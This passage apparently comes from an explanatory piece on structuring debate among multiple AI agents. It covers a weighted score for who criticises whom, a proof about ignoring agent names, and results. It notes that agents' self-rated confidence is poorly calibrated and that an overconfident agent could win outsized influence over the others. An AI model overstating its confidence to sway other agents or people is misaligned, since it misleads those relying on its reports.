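*T* is higher when confident agents criticise unsure ones that gave a different answer. *I* is higher when the arrangement relies on agents whose earlier criticisms the others often accepted, and *L* is higher when it relies on critics with low confidence. The three weights α are fixed in advance. The score doesn't depend on the agents' names or positions. The method beat the strongest competing form of debate by up to nine points.

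Feng and colleagues also prove that ignoring names does not reduce accuracy on average if the agents are interchangeable. If one of them is known to be better, its name carries useful information and the proof no longer applies. Another weakness of the method is that it relies on agents' ratings of their own confidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60–70% confidence. An overconfident agent could therefore get more chances to persuade the others, at least until the penalty for past influence offset its high ratings. An orchestrator could replace these ratings with each agent's record on questions with known answers, but it would then have to know which agent is which.
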